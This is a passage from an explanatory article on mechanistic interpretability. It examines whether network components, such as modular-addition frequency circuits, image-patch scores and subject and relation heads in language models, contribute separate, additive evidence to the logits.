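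The intermediate strengths show that the response was smooth, but Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. They also chose the 81 directions because the directions' weights visibly promoted or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion that oppose the core may not be typical. Still, the result is consistent with how the name movers' backups behaved. The backups already contributed 0.57 before Gong and colleagues removed any of the three heads, and they responded more strongly as more of the heads were removed.

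Cancellation of this kind seems to be common in ordinary use. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one wrote. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, where 0 would mean unrelated directions and −1 exactly opposite ones. The pattern was absent early in training. It didn't occur in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads in that model.

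For the tests in this section, a component and whatever cancels its output should therefore count as one sub-circuit. The head that adds 1 and the neuron that subtracts 0.7 together supply 0.3 nats of evidence. If tested separately, they would show a strong correlation within each class and a strong interaction, even if their sum were perfectly weighted evidence.

### Choosing what to put in a component's place

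The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed output. Setting the output to zero pushes the network into unnatural states and tends to disturb the normalisation most. Rushing and Nanda studied one head of a small model, Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most. Zero ablation reduced the normalisation scale every time, while replacing the output with its value on unrelated text reduced it 91% of the time.

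Ahmad and colleagues point out that the usual replacements also remove different amounts of the signal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to zero goes past the value for "false", which adds evidence for the wrong answer instead of removing evidence for the right one. On another pair of statements with activations of 1 and −1, zero would be neutral. Margins from zero ablation can therefore mix prompts where the signal is missing with prompts where it is reversed.

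Small changes avoid unnatural activations but make the interaction test too easy to pass, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interaction is limited by the product of how far the replacement moves the component and how far the altered prompt moves the rest of the network. Halving both distances roughly halves each separate effect but cuts the interaction to about a quarter.

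Their measurements fit this. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by importance, once by noising and once by denoising. The two methods should give the same ranking if there are no interactions. When the two prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural, the rankings correlated at 0.996. In the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.92 when the altered prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when the prompts differed more. In the larger GPT-2 medium, it was as low as 0.15. An interaction near zero is therefore good evidence of separate terms only if the replacements change the components' outputs about as much as those outputs differ between the real prompts we want to explain.

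## Do small networks and image classifiers work this way?

Small networks trained on modular addition come close to working this way. Their logits are sums of a few nearly separate terms, although the terms aren't weights of evidence in the usual sense. There is much less evidence about image classifiers.

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. When *p* is 11, for example, 7 + 9 gives 5. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer does this for *p* = 113. The network has one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and then answered nearly all the others correctly. It has no normalisation step, so its logits are an exact sum of its components' contributions, with no scale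 to hold fixed.

### Adding on a circle

The network represents each number as an angle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, so adding 1 to *a* turns the angle by *k*/*p* of a full circle. The embedding stores the angle as two numbers, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and does the same for *b*.

The attention heads and MLP neurons then multiply these waves together. An attention head can do this because it multiplies what it fetches by an attention weight, and here both are waves. If *A* and *B* are the angles of the two numbers, the right combination of products gives the cosine of their sum:

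$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B.$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The sum *A* + *B* is $w_k(a+b)$, the angle of *a* + *b*. The network needs no separate step to take the remainder, because adding *p* to a number changes its angle by a whole number of full turns.

The last step compares the sum with each candidate answer *c*. The network multiplies $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ by $\cos(w_k c)$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ by $\sin(w_k c)$, and adds the results to get $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. The factors that depend on *c* are fixed weights in the output matrix, so this step is linear. Adding up the frequencies gives the logit:

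$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right).$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer. At the wrong answers, the cosines disagree and partly cancel.

The network Nanda and colleagues studied uses only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula explains 95% of the variance in its logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values even lowered the loss on new questions, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

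### Eleven numbers and two frequencies

Take 7 + 9 with *p* = 11, and let each wave have a height of 1.

| Candidates | Distance from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 and 6 | 1 | 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.70 |
| 3 and 7 | 2 | 0.42 | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| 2 and 8 | 3 | −0.14 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 9 | 4 | −0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 0 and 10 | 5 | −0.96 | −0.65 | −1.61 |

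With frequency 1 alone, the right answer leads the closest wrong answers by only 0.16. Frequency 3 alone gives the same lead, but over different wrong answers. With both frequencies, the right answer leads by 1.30, while doubling the height of frequency 1 would give a lead of 0.32. With all five possible frequencies, it leads every wrong answer by 5.5.

The difference grows much larger once the softmax exponentiates the scores. If the network uses frequency 1 alone and multiplies it by 10, the right answer gets a probability of 71%. Multiplying by 20 instead raises the probability to 92%. Using both frequencies, each multiplied by 10, raises it to 99.9995%.

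With a single frequency, the right answer leads by even less when *p* is 113, about 0.0015. Nanda and colleagues point out that frequency 14 gives candidates 8 places away a score of 0.998, but frequency 35 gives them −0.990. If all five of their network's frequencies had a height of 1, the right answer would lead by 2.41, and the next-highest candidates would be 16 places away on either side.

### Removing frequencies

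Nanda and colleagues removed frequencies from the network's logits and also removed the corresponding directions from the output of the MLP layer. There are ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency.

| What the network keeps | Loss on new questions |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Only the five key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Only the ten key directions in the MLP output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
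| Everything in the MLP output except those directions | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the key directions the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, each used three or four key frequencies. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

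This is strong evidence that the network relies on these frequencies, but it doesn't test whether separate parts compute them. The step from the MLP output to the logits is linear, so deleting two frequencies at that stage must change each logit by the sum of the changes from deleting each one alone, even if the two frequencies depended on each other earlier in the network.

The neurons provide better evidence of separateness. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the neuron's variance. Neurons that share a frequency contribute almost nothing to the logits except waves of that frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas, the loss rose by only 3%.

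The attention heads are less neatly divided: two work mainly at one frequency each, while the other two pass on all five. But the attention weights of those last two add up to almost exactly 1 on every question, so together they just make the input waves larger by a fixed amount. The network therefore nearly has one sub-circuit per frequency, even though the sub-circuits share some heads.

### Is a frequency a piece of evidence?

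Evidence normally involves uncertainty, but this task has none. The right answer determines the angle of the sum at every frequency, so the angles are independent given the answer, but only because they can't vary. Each angle also determines the answer, because 113 is prime, so no two answers have the same angle at a given frequency. Knowing one angle exactly therefore gives an infinite likelihood ratio for the right answer over any other, and the other four angles add no information.

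Because of this, tests that compare a network's terms with the right answers don't work. If the formula held exactly, a frequency would contribute the same amount to the margin between two given answers every time the first was right, so there would be no variation to correlate. Logistic regression wouldn't converge to a finite slope either, because each frequency's contribution would separate the two answers perfectly and a larger slope would always fit better.

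The cosines do become weights of evidence if we imagine that the angles are noisy. Suppose a sub-circuit gets a reading θ of the angle, and if *c* is the right answer, the probability density of the reading is proportional to

$$e^{\kappa \cos(\theta - w_k c)}.$$

This is the von Mises distribution, a standard bell curve for angles, and a larger κ means smaller errors. The log-likelihood of candidate *c* is $\kappa\cos(\theta - w_k c)$ plus a constant that doesn't depend on *c*. If the reading is exactly $w_k(a+b)$, the cosine term is the network's term with $\alpha_k = \kappa$. So if the errors at different frequencies are independent, Bayes' rule combines the readings by adding these cosine terms.

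With κ = 10, the errors would typically be just under 20 degrees. The real network combines its angles as a Bayesian reasoner would combine noisy measurements, but its angles aren't noisy like this, and the task doesn't make any particular κ correct. When every answer is certain, higher waves always lower the loss, so only the limits on the network's weights keep their height finite.

Vaintrob lists modular addition as an example in the post that compares circuits to forecasters. Vaintrob claims that the frequencies provide independent information in a suitable random model, and that this model provably approximates the real network, but leaves both the model and the proof for a possible later post.

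A natural model treats the frequencies as random. At the right answer the cosine is always 1, so *m* frequencies give a total of *m*. At any wrong answer, the cosine at a randomly chosen frequency averages almost zero, and separate choices give independent values, so the total is usually much smaller. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use a model of this kind in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They estimate that with ln *p* random frequencies, there is at least an even chance that the right answer's total exceeds every wrong answer's total by more than 0.156*m*. For *p* = 113, ln *p* is about 4.7, close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

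McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is a heuristic. Their derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which exaggerates the gap between the correct answer's logit and those of the wrong answers. The independence in this model also comes from the choice of frequencies, not from the questions. A trained network's frequencies are fixed, so the wrong answers with the closest logits are at the same offsets from the correct answer on every question.

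### Narrowing down the candidates

McCracken and colleagues prefer to compare the network's method to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result in number theory. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first condition leaves thirteen candidates (3, 10, 17 and so on) and the second leaves seven (10, 23, 36 and so on). Only 10 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees a single match because 7 and 13 have no common factor and their product is 91.

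This fits Bayes' rule too. A remainder has a probability of 1 under the candidates that match it and 0 under the others, so its log-likelihood is zero or minus infinity. Adding the log-likelihoods of the two remainders leaves only candidates that match both. If all 91 answers are equally likely, neither remainder gives any information about the other, so the second adds new information, unlike a second exact angle on a clock with 113 hours.

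A prime number such as 113 can't be split like this, so McCracken and colleagues propose an approximate version, in which each frequency gives higher scores to candidates near the peaks of its wave. In the example with eleven numbers, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and frequency 3 gives positive scores to 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9. Only 5 is in both sets. The real network adds scores instead of crossing out candidates, so a high score at one frequency can partly make up for a low score at another.

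When *p* is prime, extra frequencies help separate the right answer from the wrong answers closest to it, which a single cosine barely distinguishes. They don't supply missing information about the answer, since one exact angle contains all of it.

To see how widely the description applies, McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. The number of frequencies the networks learned grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus *p*, for moduli up to 4,999 in the simpler networks. With a modulus of 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with it, as the exact theorem would suggest. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every possible frequency, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so sharply.

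### Errors that cancel by design

Later work has looked more closely at how neurons of the same frequency combine. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on all the questions for *p* = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency and on a phase φ, which says where its wave starts. If each neuron squares its input, which makes the mathematics easier, its contribution to the logit of *c* is proportional to

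$$\cos^2\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\big[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the phase, and He and colleagues call them noise that the neurons remove by majority voting. Three neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees cancel both noise terms exactly, whereas three independent voters would reduce the noise only by a factor of about 1.7 relative to the signal. The noise cancels because the neurons' errors depend on one another, so a single neuron is too small a unit to count as a piece of evidence.

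*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows that the neurons can work with less coordination. It proves that if the phases are random, a network with ordinary ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The result holds for any non-zero frequencies, even if all the neurons share one. A single frequency is therefore enough in principle, though a narrow lead for the right answer leaves little room for error.

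The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel, and it depends on the difference between the two inputs. A frequency can therefore contribute strongly to one question and hardly at all to another with the same answer. Over all the questions with a given answer, the difference takes every possible value once, and waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full cycle. The contributions of different frequencies to the margin between two answers are therefore uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because they all depend on the same difference. Measuring correlations within each answer would miss this dependence.

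The factor also creates false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 7 + 9 with *p* = 11, these are at 3 and 7. If the network uses all the frequencies equally, the formula from He and colleagues gives logits of 4.5 for the right answer, 1.75 for each false peak and −1 for everything else, in arbitrary units. The right answer still has the highest logit, but the network consistently ranks 2*a* and 2*b* second, even though no evidence about the sum supports them.

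The basic pattern has held up under different training methods. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on modular addition with *p* = 31 using a range of learning rules, and every rule that led to generalisation produced the same kind of wave computation. The effective number of neurons involved ranged from 154 to 254 out of 256. For the two networks at these extremes, a fitted sum of waves classified every unseen question correctly. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) also reports single-frequency neurons with a spread of phases on a generalised form of modular addition.

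### Classifying images by adding up patches

Vaintrob writes that simple convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, seem to process evidence from an animal's nose and ear separately. Vaintrob also reports seeing similar decompositions, with Nina Panickssery, in networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The post gives no measurements for either claim, so both are tentative.

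The best-known experiment on this question is in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019). The paper describes image classifiers called BagNets, which score each small patch of a picture separately and average the scores over all the patches. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, a BagNet using patches 33 pixels wide had the right category among its top five guesses for 87.6% of pictures.

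A BagNet satisfies the first two claims about a sum of logits by design, because each patch adds a term that depends only on that patch. The third claim, that the patches are independent evidence once the class is known, is much less plausible. Neighbouring patches overlap, and even distant ones share the same lighting and animal. If one patch of a dog shows curly fur, others probably do too, even once we know that the picture shows a dog. Training can adjust the overall size of the scores to allow for this, but it doesn't make the patches independent.

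The success of BagNets shows that adding up local evidence is enough to classify many photographs, but not that ordinary networks work this way. Brendel and Bethge used BagNets to find the most informative eight-pixel-wide squares in a picture, then masked those squares in the input to standard networks. This reduced the standard networks' confidence more than masking squares chosen by several methods that had direct access to those networks. So the same parts of a picture tend to matter to both kinds of classifier.

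VGG-16, an older network, lost the most confidence, while deeper and more accurate networks were more robust. Brendel and Bethge take this as a further sign that deeper networks make more use of relationships between distant parts of a picture. That is plausible, but they measured the drop in probability, which tends to be smaller for networks that start with a higher probability. Testing whether the parts' contributions add would require measuring logit differences with regions masked both separately and together.

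### Vision transformers

Most of the newer evidence concerns vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They also have a residual stream, so their logits can be decomposed in the same way. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses this decomposition on BEiT to find the components that bias it toward convex shapes when it fills in a hidden part of a picture. The paper calls a component's direct effect on the logits its "independent vote". These effects add up, but they aren't necessarily independent, because a later component's output can depend on what earlier ones added to the stream.

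Many vision transformers take their final answer from a class token, an extra vector that gathers information from all the patches. How strongly a patch responds to this token can be a poor guide to how much evidence the patch provides. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, a 2026 study, scored patches based on this response and found that the highest-scoring ones mostly came from the background. Masking over half the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not lower accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking 70% of the patches, starting with the lowest-scoring, lowered accuracy by as much as 60%.

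The likely explanation is that information about the object spreads into the background patches as the network processes the picture. The masking results show that a few patches can be enough, but they don't show whether the patches' effects add or the patches are redundant.

*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) proves that patch scores can mislead even when a classifier is working perfectly. In the vision transformer that it analyses, the score of patch *n* for category *i* is

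$$\log\!\left(\frac{e^{\psi_{i,n}}}{\alpha} + v_i\right) + \beta_i,$$

where $e^{\psi_{i,n}}$ measures how well the patch fits the category, $v_i$ is a total that includes all the patches, and α is a single number that has no effect on the class token's logits. Suppose $v_i$ is 10, and the fit is 5 for a patch of the object and 1 for a patch of background. If α is 1, the object's patch scores 0.31 higher than the background. If α is −2, it scores 0.24 lower, and if α is very large, the two scores are almost equal. The network classifies every picture identically in all three cases.

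## Do language models add up separate contributions when they recall facts or calculate?

Language models add up separate contributions to some extent. When a model recalls a fact, some of its components promote words connected with the subject and others promote answers of the right type, so the right answer gets support from both. In arithmetic, many neurons each promote answers with some property, such as a certain size or last digit, although the model first has to combine the two numbers non-linearly. Researchers have found good evidence that some of these contributions are separate, but much less evidence that they are correctly weighted or independent.

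### The additive motif

Chughtai and colleagues use the name "additive motif" for models that produce answers by summing several contributions. Their definition has three conditions:

1. Several components each directly raise the right answer's logit, measured relative to the average over all words.
2. The components are different in kind, so they promote noticeably different sets of words.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if no single component ranks that answer first.

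Their toy network for multiples of 6 meets all three, because its two sub-circuits pick out different numbers and neither is enough alone. A network that had memorised the multiples of 6 would give the same answers without being additive in this sense.

The second condition rules out the crudest form of double counting, in which a network becomes more confident by adding two identical components. But two components can promote different words and still rely on the same information. The first condition is also fairly weak, since a component can raise an answer relative to the average word without raising it relative to the closest competing words.

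### How the Colosseum leads to Italy

The main example is the prompt *Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of*. Many words are connected with the subject, including *Italy*, *Rome* and *ruins*. Many words could also follow the relation "is in the country of", including *Italy*, *Spain* and *Greece*. *Italy* belongs to both groups. With made-up contributions, the sum might look like this:

| | *Italy* | *Rome* | *Spain* |
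|---|---|---|---|
| From the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| From the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability | 84% | 11% | 4% |

The subject alone would leave *Italy* and *Rome* tied at 49%, and the relation alone would leave *Italy* and *Spain* tied at 47%.

Both groups appear in the output of Pythia-2.8b, the model that Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied. *Italy* has the highest logit, followed by *Albania* and *Rome*. When the prompt asks which sport the American football player Tom Brady plays, *football* ranks first, *golf* third, *baseball* fourth and *quarterback* fifth.

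To trace these contributions, Chughtai and colleagues split each attention head's logit contribution according to the tokens it came from. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. If $A_k$ is the attention weight on token *k*, $v_k$ is the vector the head computes from that token, and $u_y$ and ρ are the unembedding vector and the normalisation scale as before, the head adds

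$$\sum_k A_k\,\frac{u_y \cdot v_k}{\rho}$$

to the logit of answer *y*, with one term for each token.

Chughtai and colleagues averaged these terms over all prompts with the same relation. In a subject head, the subject's tokens contribute more than ten times as much to the right answer's logit as the relation's tokens do. In a relation head, the relation's tokens contribute more than ten times as much as the subject's. All other heads are mixed. They admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. The fourth mechanism is the MLP layers at the last position.

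| Mechanism | What it promotes | Share of the right answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Words connected with the subject | 18% |
| Relation heads | Answers of the right type | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both, often with the right answer ahead | 27% |
| MLP layers | Answers of the right type | 30% |

(The shares leave out several components that lower the right answer's logit.)

These are shares of the centred logit, so they don't measure evidence for *Italy* over *Spain*. Relation heads raise many other countries about as much as the right one, and the MLP layers raise the right one less than other countries. Over half of the logit therefore does little or nothing to separate the right country from the others. This is reasonable by Bayes' rule, because a question that asks for a country is strong evidence for *Italy* over *Rome* but no evidence for *Italy* over *Spain*.

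Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct contribution to the logits, which raised the loss for all eight relations they report. For "is in the country of", the average loss rose from 0.51 to 1.79 without the subject heads and to 4.13 without the relation heads. A loss of 0.51 means a 60% probability for the right answer, and 4.13 means less than 2%. For "plays the sport of", removing the subject heads raised the loss only from 0.68 to 0.79. Mixed heads probably supplied most of the information about the athlete there, since they were seven of the ten heads with the largest contributions.

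This is good evidence that the model uses all four mechanisms, but not that they are separate, because direct contributions to the logits add up in any transformer if the normalisation is fixed.

### Promoting facts that the question doesn't ask for

The best evidence that the contributions are separate is that subject heads "misfire". When the prompt is *Michael Jordan is from the country of*, a subject head still adds substantially to the logit of *basketball*. One head in layer 22 attends almost entirely to Michael Jordan whatever the question is, and *basketball* is the only sport it promotes.

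Chughtai and colleagues tested some subject heads by making them attend only to the subject's last token and reading off the words they promoted. One of the heads used for sports promoted *tennis* for Roger Federer, *soccer* for David Beckham and *fight* for the Colosseum. A contribution that doesn't change with the question depends only on its own signal, which the second of the three claims about a sum of logits requires. Promoting irrelevant words does little harm as long as the right answer gets much more support in total.

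Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of exceptions, all connected with countries. These subject heads attend more strongly to the subject when the question asks for a country or a city, so the size of their contribution depends on the relation too.

Chughtai and colleagues ran a similar test on the relation heads. They took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete and inserted them into a prompt about another. On average, this did not make the model worse at naming the second athlete's sport. When they repeated the experiment with countries, the probability of the right answer did not fall on average, but its margin over the other prompt's answer fell slightly, so these heads may carry a little information about the subject.

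A relation head's signal can be broader than the relation. The top relation head for "plays the sport of" promotes *games* most strongly, but it also promotes *violin* slightly more than *basketball*, so it seems to promote things that one can play, not only sports.

### Subject information in the relation's words

Mixed heads don't fit neatly into this division because they draw on both the subject's and the relation's tokens. For *Michael Jordan plays the sport of*, one mixed head adds 0.40 to the logit of *basketball* from the subject's tokens and 1.03 from the relation's tokens. The relation's tokens add slightly more to *games*, 1.08, but *basketball* has the higher total, 1.43 to 1.35.

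Another mixed head uses the tokens "is in the country of" to promote *Italy* more than any other word. These relation tokens favour *Italy* only because earlier layers have already copied information about the Colosseum into their positions. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the earlier relation tokens from attending to the subject, *Italy* fell from 1st to 16th among the words the head promoted from the relation tokens.

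The effect was less consistent across all 18 combinations of head and prompt tested. The right answer's rank got worse in eleven, stayed the same in four and improved in three. On average it fell by 167 places, but nearly all of that drop came from one case where the answer already ranked below 22,000th.

Leakage was more common in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. One of its heads attended only to the relation's words, but still promoted *basketball* for Michael Jordan and *soccer* for David Beckham. When Chughtai and colleagues stopped the relation's words from attending to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for every player. So the tokens a head attends to don't reliably show which signals its contribution depends on. Because of leakage, the same fact about the subject can also reach the output by two routes, and the model could count it twice.

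### How far the factual evidence goes

Chughtai and colleagues wrote their 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations. They kept only prompts where the right answer's logit was among the model's ten highest, and it was usually the highest. They also looked briefly at GPT2-XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia, and found similar types of heads. They don't claim to have found every mechanism.

Chughtai and colleagues avoided ambiguous prompts such as *The Eiffel Tower is in*, which could continue with either *Paris* or *France*. This makes the mechanisms easier to identify, but the prompts they used are a poor test of calibration, since each has one right answer that the model nearly always knows. They did not compare the size of any contribution with how often the answers it promotes are right, or measure whether contributions are correlated once the answer is fixed.

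The signals probably aren't independent given the answer. If the next word is *Italy*, a sentence about a building is more likely to say "is in the country of", and one about a footballer "is from the country of". So the subject tells us something about the relation even when we know the answer. However, this kind of dependence should be much the same for *Italy* and *Spain*, so it would probably mostly cancel out of the odds between them.

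In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the Michael Jordan prompt in an 18-layer model built by the AI company Anthropic. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers. The replacement is made up of "features", units that often respond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features affected one another and the output.

They found two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which raise the logit of *basketball* and lower that of *football*. Suppressing the features at the start of either path strongly affected the logit of *basketball* but affected the other path much less.

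This supports the division between subject and relation with a different method and model, though only on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during their interventions, so they couldn't detect one path changing what the other attends to.

### Paths that merge before the output

For some questions, the model combines the subject and the relation before the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt *Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is*. "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features that promote capital cities in general. Both groups then feed into features that promote *Austin* specifically.

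Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for capital cities made it give answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer *Sacramento*. Arora and colleagues got similar results in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of features from a trained replacement model.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding contributions might explain how a model answers two-step questions in a single pass. Adding can explain part of this example, since *Austin* is both a capital and connected with Texas. But the model first has to get from Dallas to Texas, which is a separate step. The features for *Austin* also combine the two paths before the output, so their contribution isn't evidence from one path alone. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about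 a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples may not be typical.

### Arithmetic with many simple rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete prompts like *226 − 68 =*. The main model, Llama3-8B, represents every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it must produce the whole answer at once. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position. The MLP layers in the second half of the network then compute the answer.

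An MLP layer's output is also a sum. The layer multiplies each neuron's fixed output vector by that neuron's activation and adds up the results. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. They could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules, which they call heuristics. For example, one neuron in layer 24 activates when a subtraction's result is between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range.

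A made-up example shows how such rules might combine. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another adds 2 to every number ending in 8, and a third adds 2 to every number from 140 to 165. The right answer, 158, gets 6, and no other number gets more than 4. The waves in modular addition narrow down the candidates in much the same way.

Only some of the neurons contribute in this direct way. Nikankin and colleagues distinguish direct heuristics from indirect ones. Direct heuristics respond to both numbers and promote possible results, and their contributions add up at the output. Indirect heuristics respond to one number and affect the output mainly by passing information to neurons in later layers.

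When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on questions where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other questions fell less. Removing neurons for several of a question's rules together reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for unrelated rules.

These results show that the rules matter for the questions they fit, but they don't show that the rules' effects on the logits add. Accuracy changes only when the right answer loses its lead over the other answers, so two small reductions in that margin can leave the answer right and a third can make it wrong. Testing whether the effects add would require comparing the margins after removing two types of rule separately and together.

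Nikankin and colleagues also looked at why the model makes mistakes by comparing 50 questions it answered correctly with 50 it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the questions it got wrong, so the errors weren't due to a shortage of rules. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on those questions, which fits the idea that the model adds up contributions and the sum is sometimes too small. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers didn't subtract what the same neurons contributed to the wrong answer the model chose.

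### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For *36+59=*, some features estimate the size of the sum and others compute its last digit. Some size features respond to sums near 92, and one group of last-digit features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

Suppose, for illustration, that the size path gives each number *x* a score of −(*x* − 92)²/18 and the last-digit path adds 5 to the score of every number ending in 5.

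| Answer | Size path | Last-digit path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | −2.7 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 95 | −0.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 105 | −9.4 | 5 | −4.4 |

The size path alone would score 92 highest, and the last-digit path gives 85, 95 and 105 the same score. Their sum is highest for 95, with odds of about 9 to 1 over 85. If the size score is the log-likelihood of a noisy estimate, and its error is independent of any error in the last digit, adding the two scores also follows from Bayes' rule.

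Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by reversing the sign of some features' activations. When they reversed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path weakened but the size path was mostly unaffected. The model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself for the last digit. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, though the same reasoning would predict 92. Suppressing the features for the numbers' approximate sizes did not affect the last-digit path.

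These experiments show that the two paths are largely separate over part of their length, but they don't measure how the paths' effects on the logits interact. Reversing a feature's sign also not only removes its evidence but can push the model towards a different answer.

### Where the two numbers have to meet

The model can't get the last digit of a sum by adding one contribution from each number. For example, 10 + 20 and 15 + 25 both end in 0, while 10 + 25 and 15 + 20 both end in 5. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, so the model needs a non-linear step that combines both numbers.

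Ameisen and colleagues point out a related limit on individual features. A feature becomes active when its total input exceeds a threshold. If a feature adds separate inputs from the two numbers and is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Such a feature therefore cannot, in one step, be active for every sum equal to 5 and no others.

The model gets around this with what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features. One recognises a 6 plus a 9, and another a 7 plus an 8. These work roughly like AND gates, and both feed into later features for sums ending in 5.

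The paths then merge in two ways. The lookup-table features for 6 + 9 directly raise the logits of numbers ending in 5, and these contributions add to those from the size path. The last-digit and size paths also meet before the output, in features for sums ending in 95, which raise the answer's logit too. Because of connections like these, Ameisen and colleagues call the circuit a "Graph of Heuristics", instead of the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues proposed.

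So the terms that add at the output are more like properties of the answer than separate evidence from each number. As in modular addition, the right answer also isn't really uncertain, so it is hard to say how much weight each term should get.

### A term for common words

In ordinary text, the outlier dimensions described by Macocco and colleagues could supply the prior. If they do, removing these dimensions should make the model favour common words less, and keeping only these dimensions should make it favour almost nothing but common words.

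Macocco and colleagues tested pythia-12b on 50,000 passages. The intact model's top predictions included 7,504 different tokens. That number rose to 11,116 when they set the outlier dimensions to zero and fell to 195 when they kept only those dimensions. With only those dimensions, *the* was the top prediction in about 30% of passages.

The outlier dimensions are active even when a rare word is the right prediction. In those cases, the combined contribution of the other dimensions can outweigh theirs, as strong evidence outweighs a prior. But a true prior would be the same for every passage, and the values of some outlier dimensions vary with how common the predicted word is, so these dimensions also seem to carry some information about the context.

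Not all language models have such a term in this form. Macocco and colleagues found the same general pattern in five of the eight models they tested. In another, opt-13b, the outlier dimensions' contributions to the word they favoured added up to almost zero, and removing these dimensions lowered accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%.

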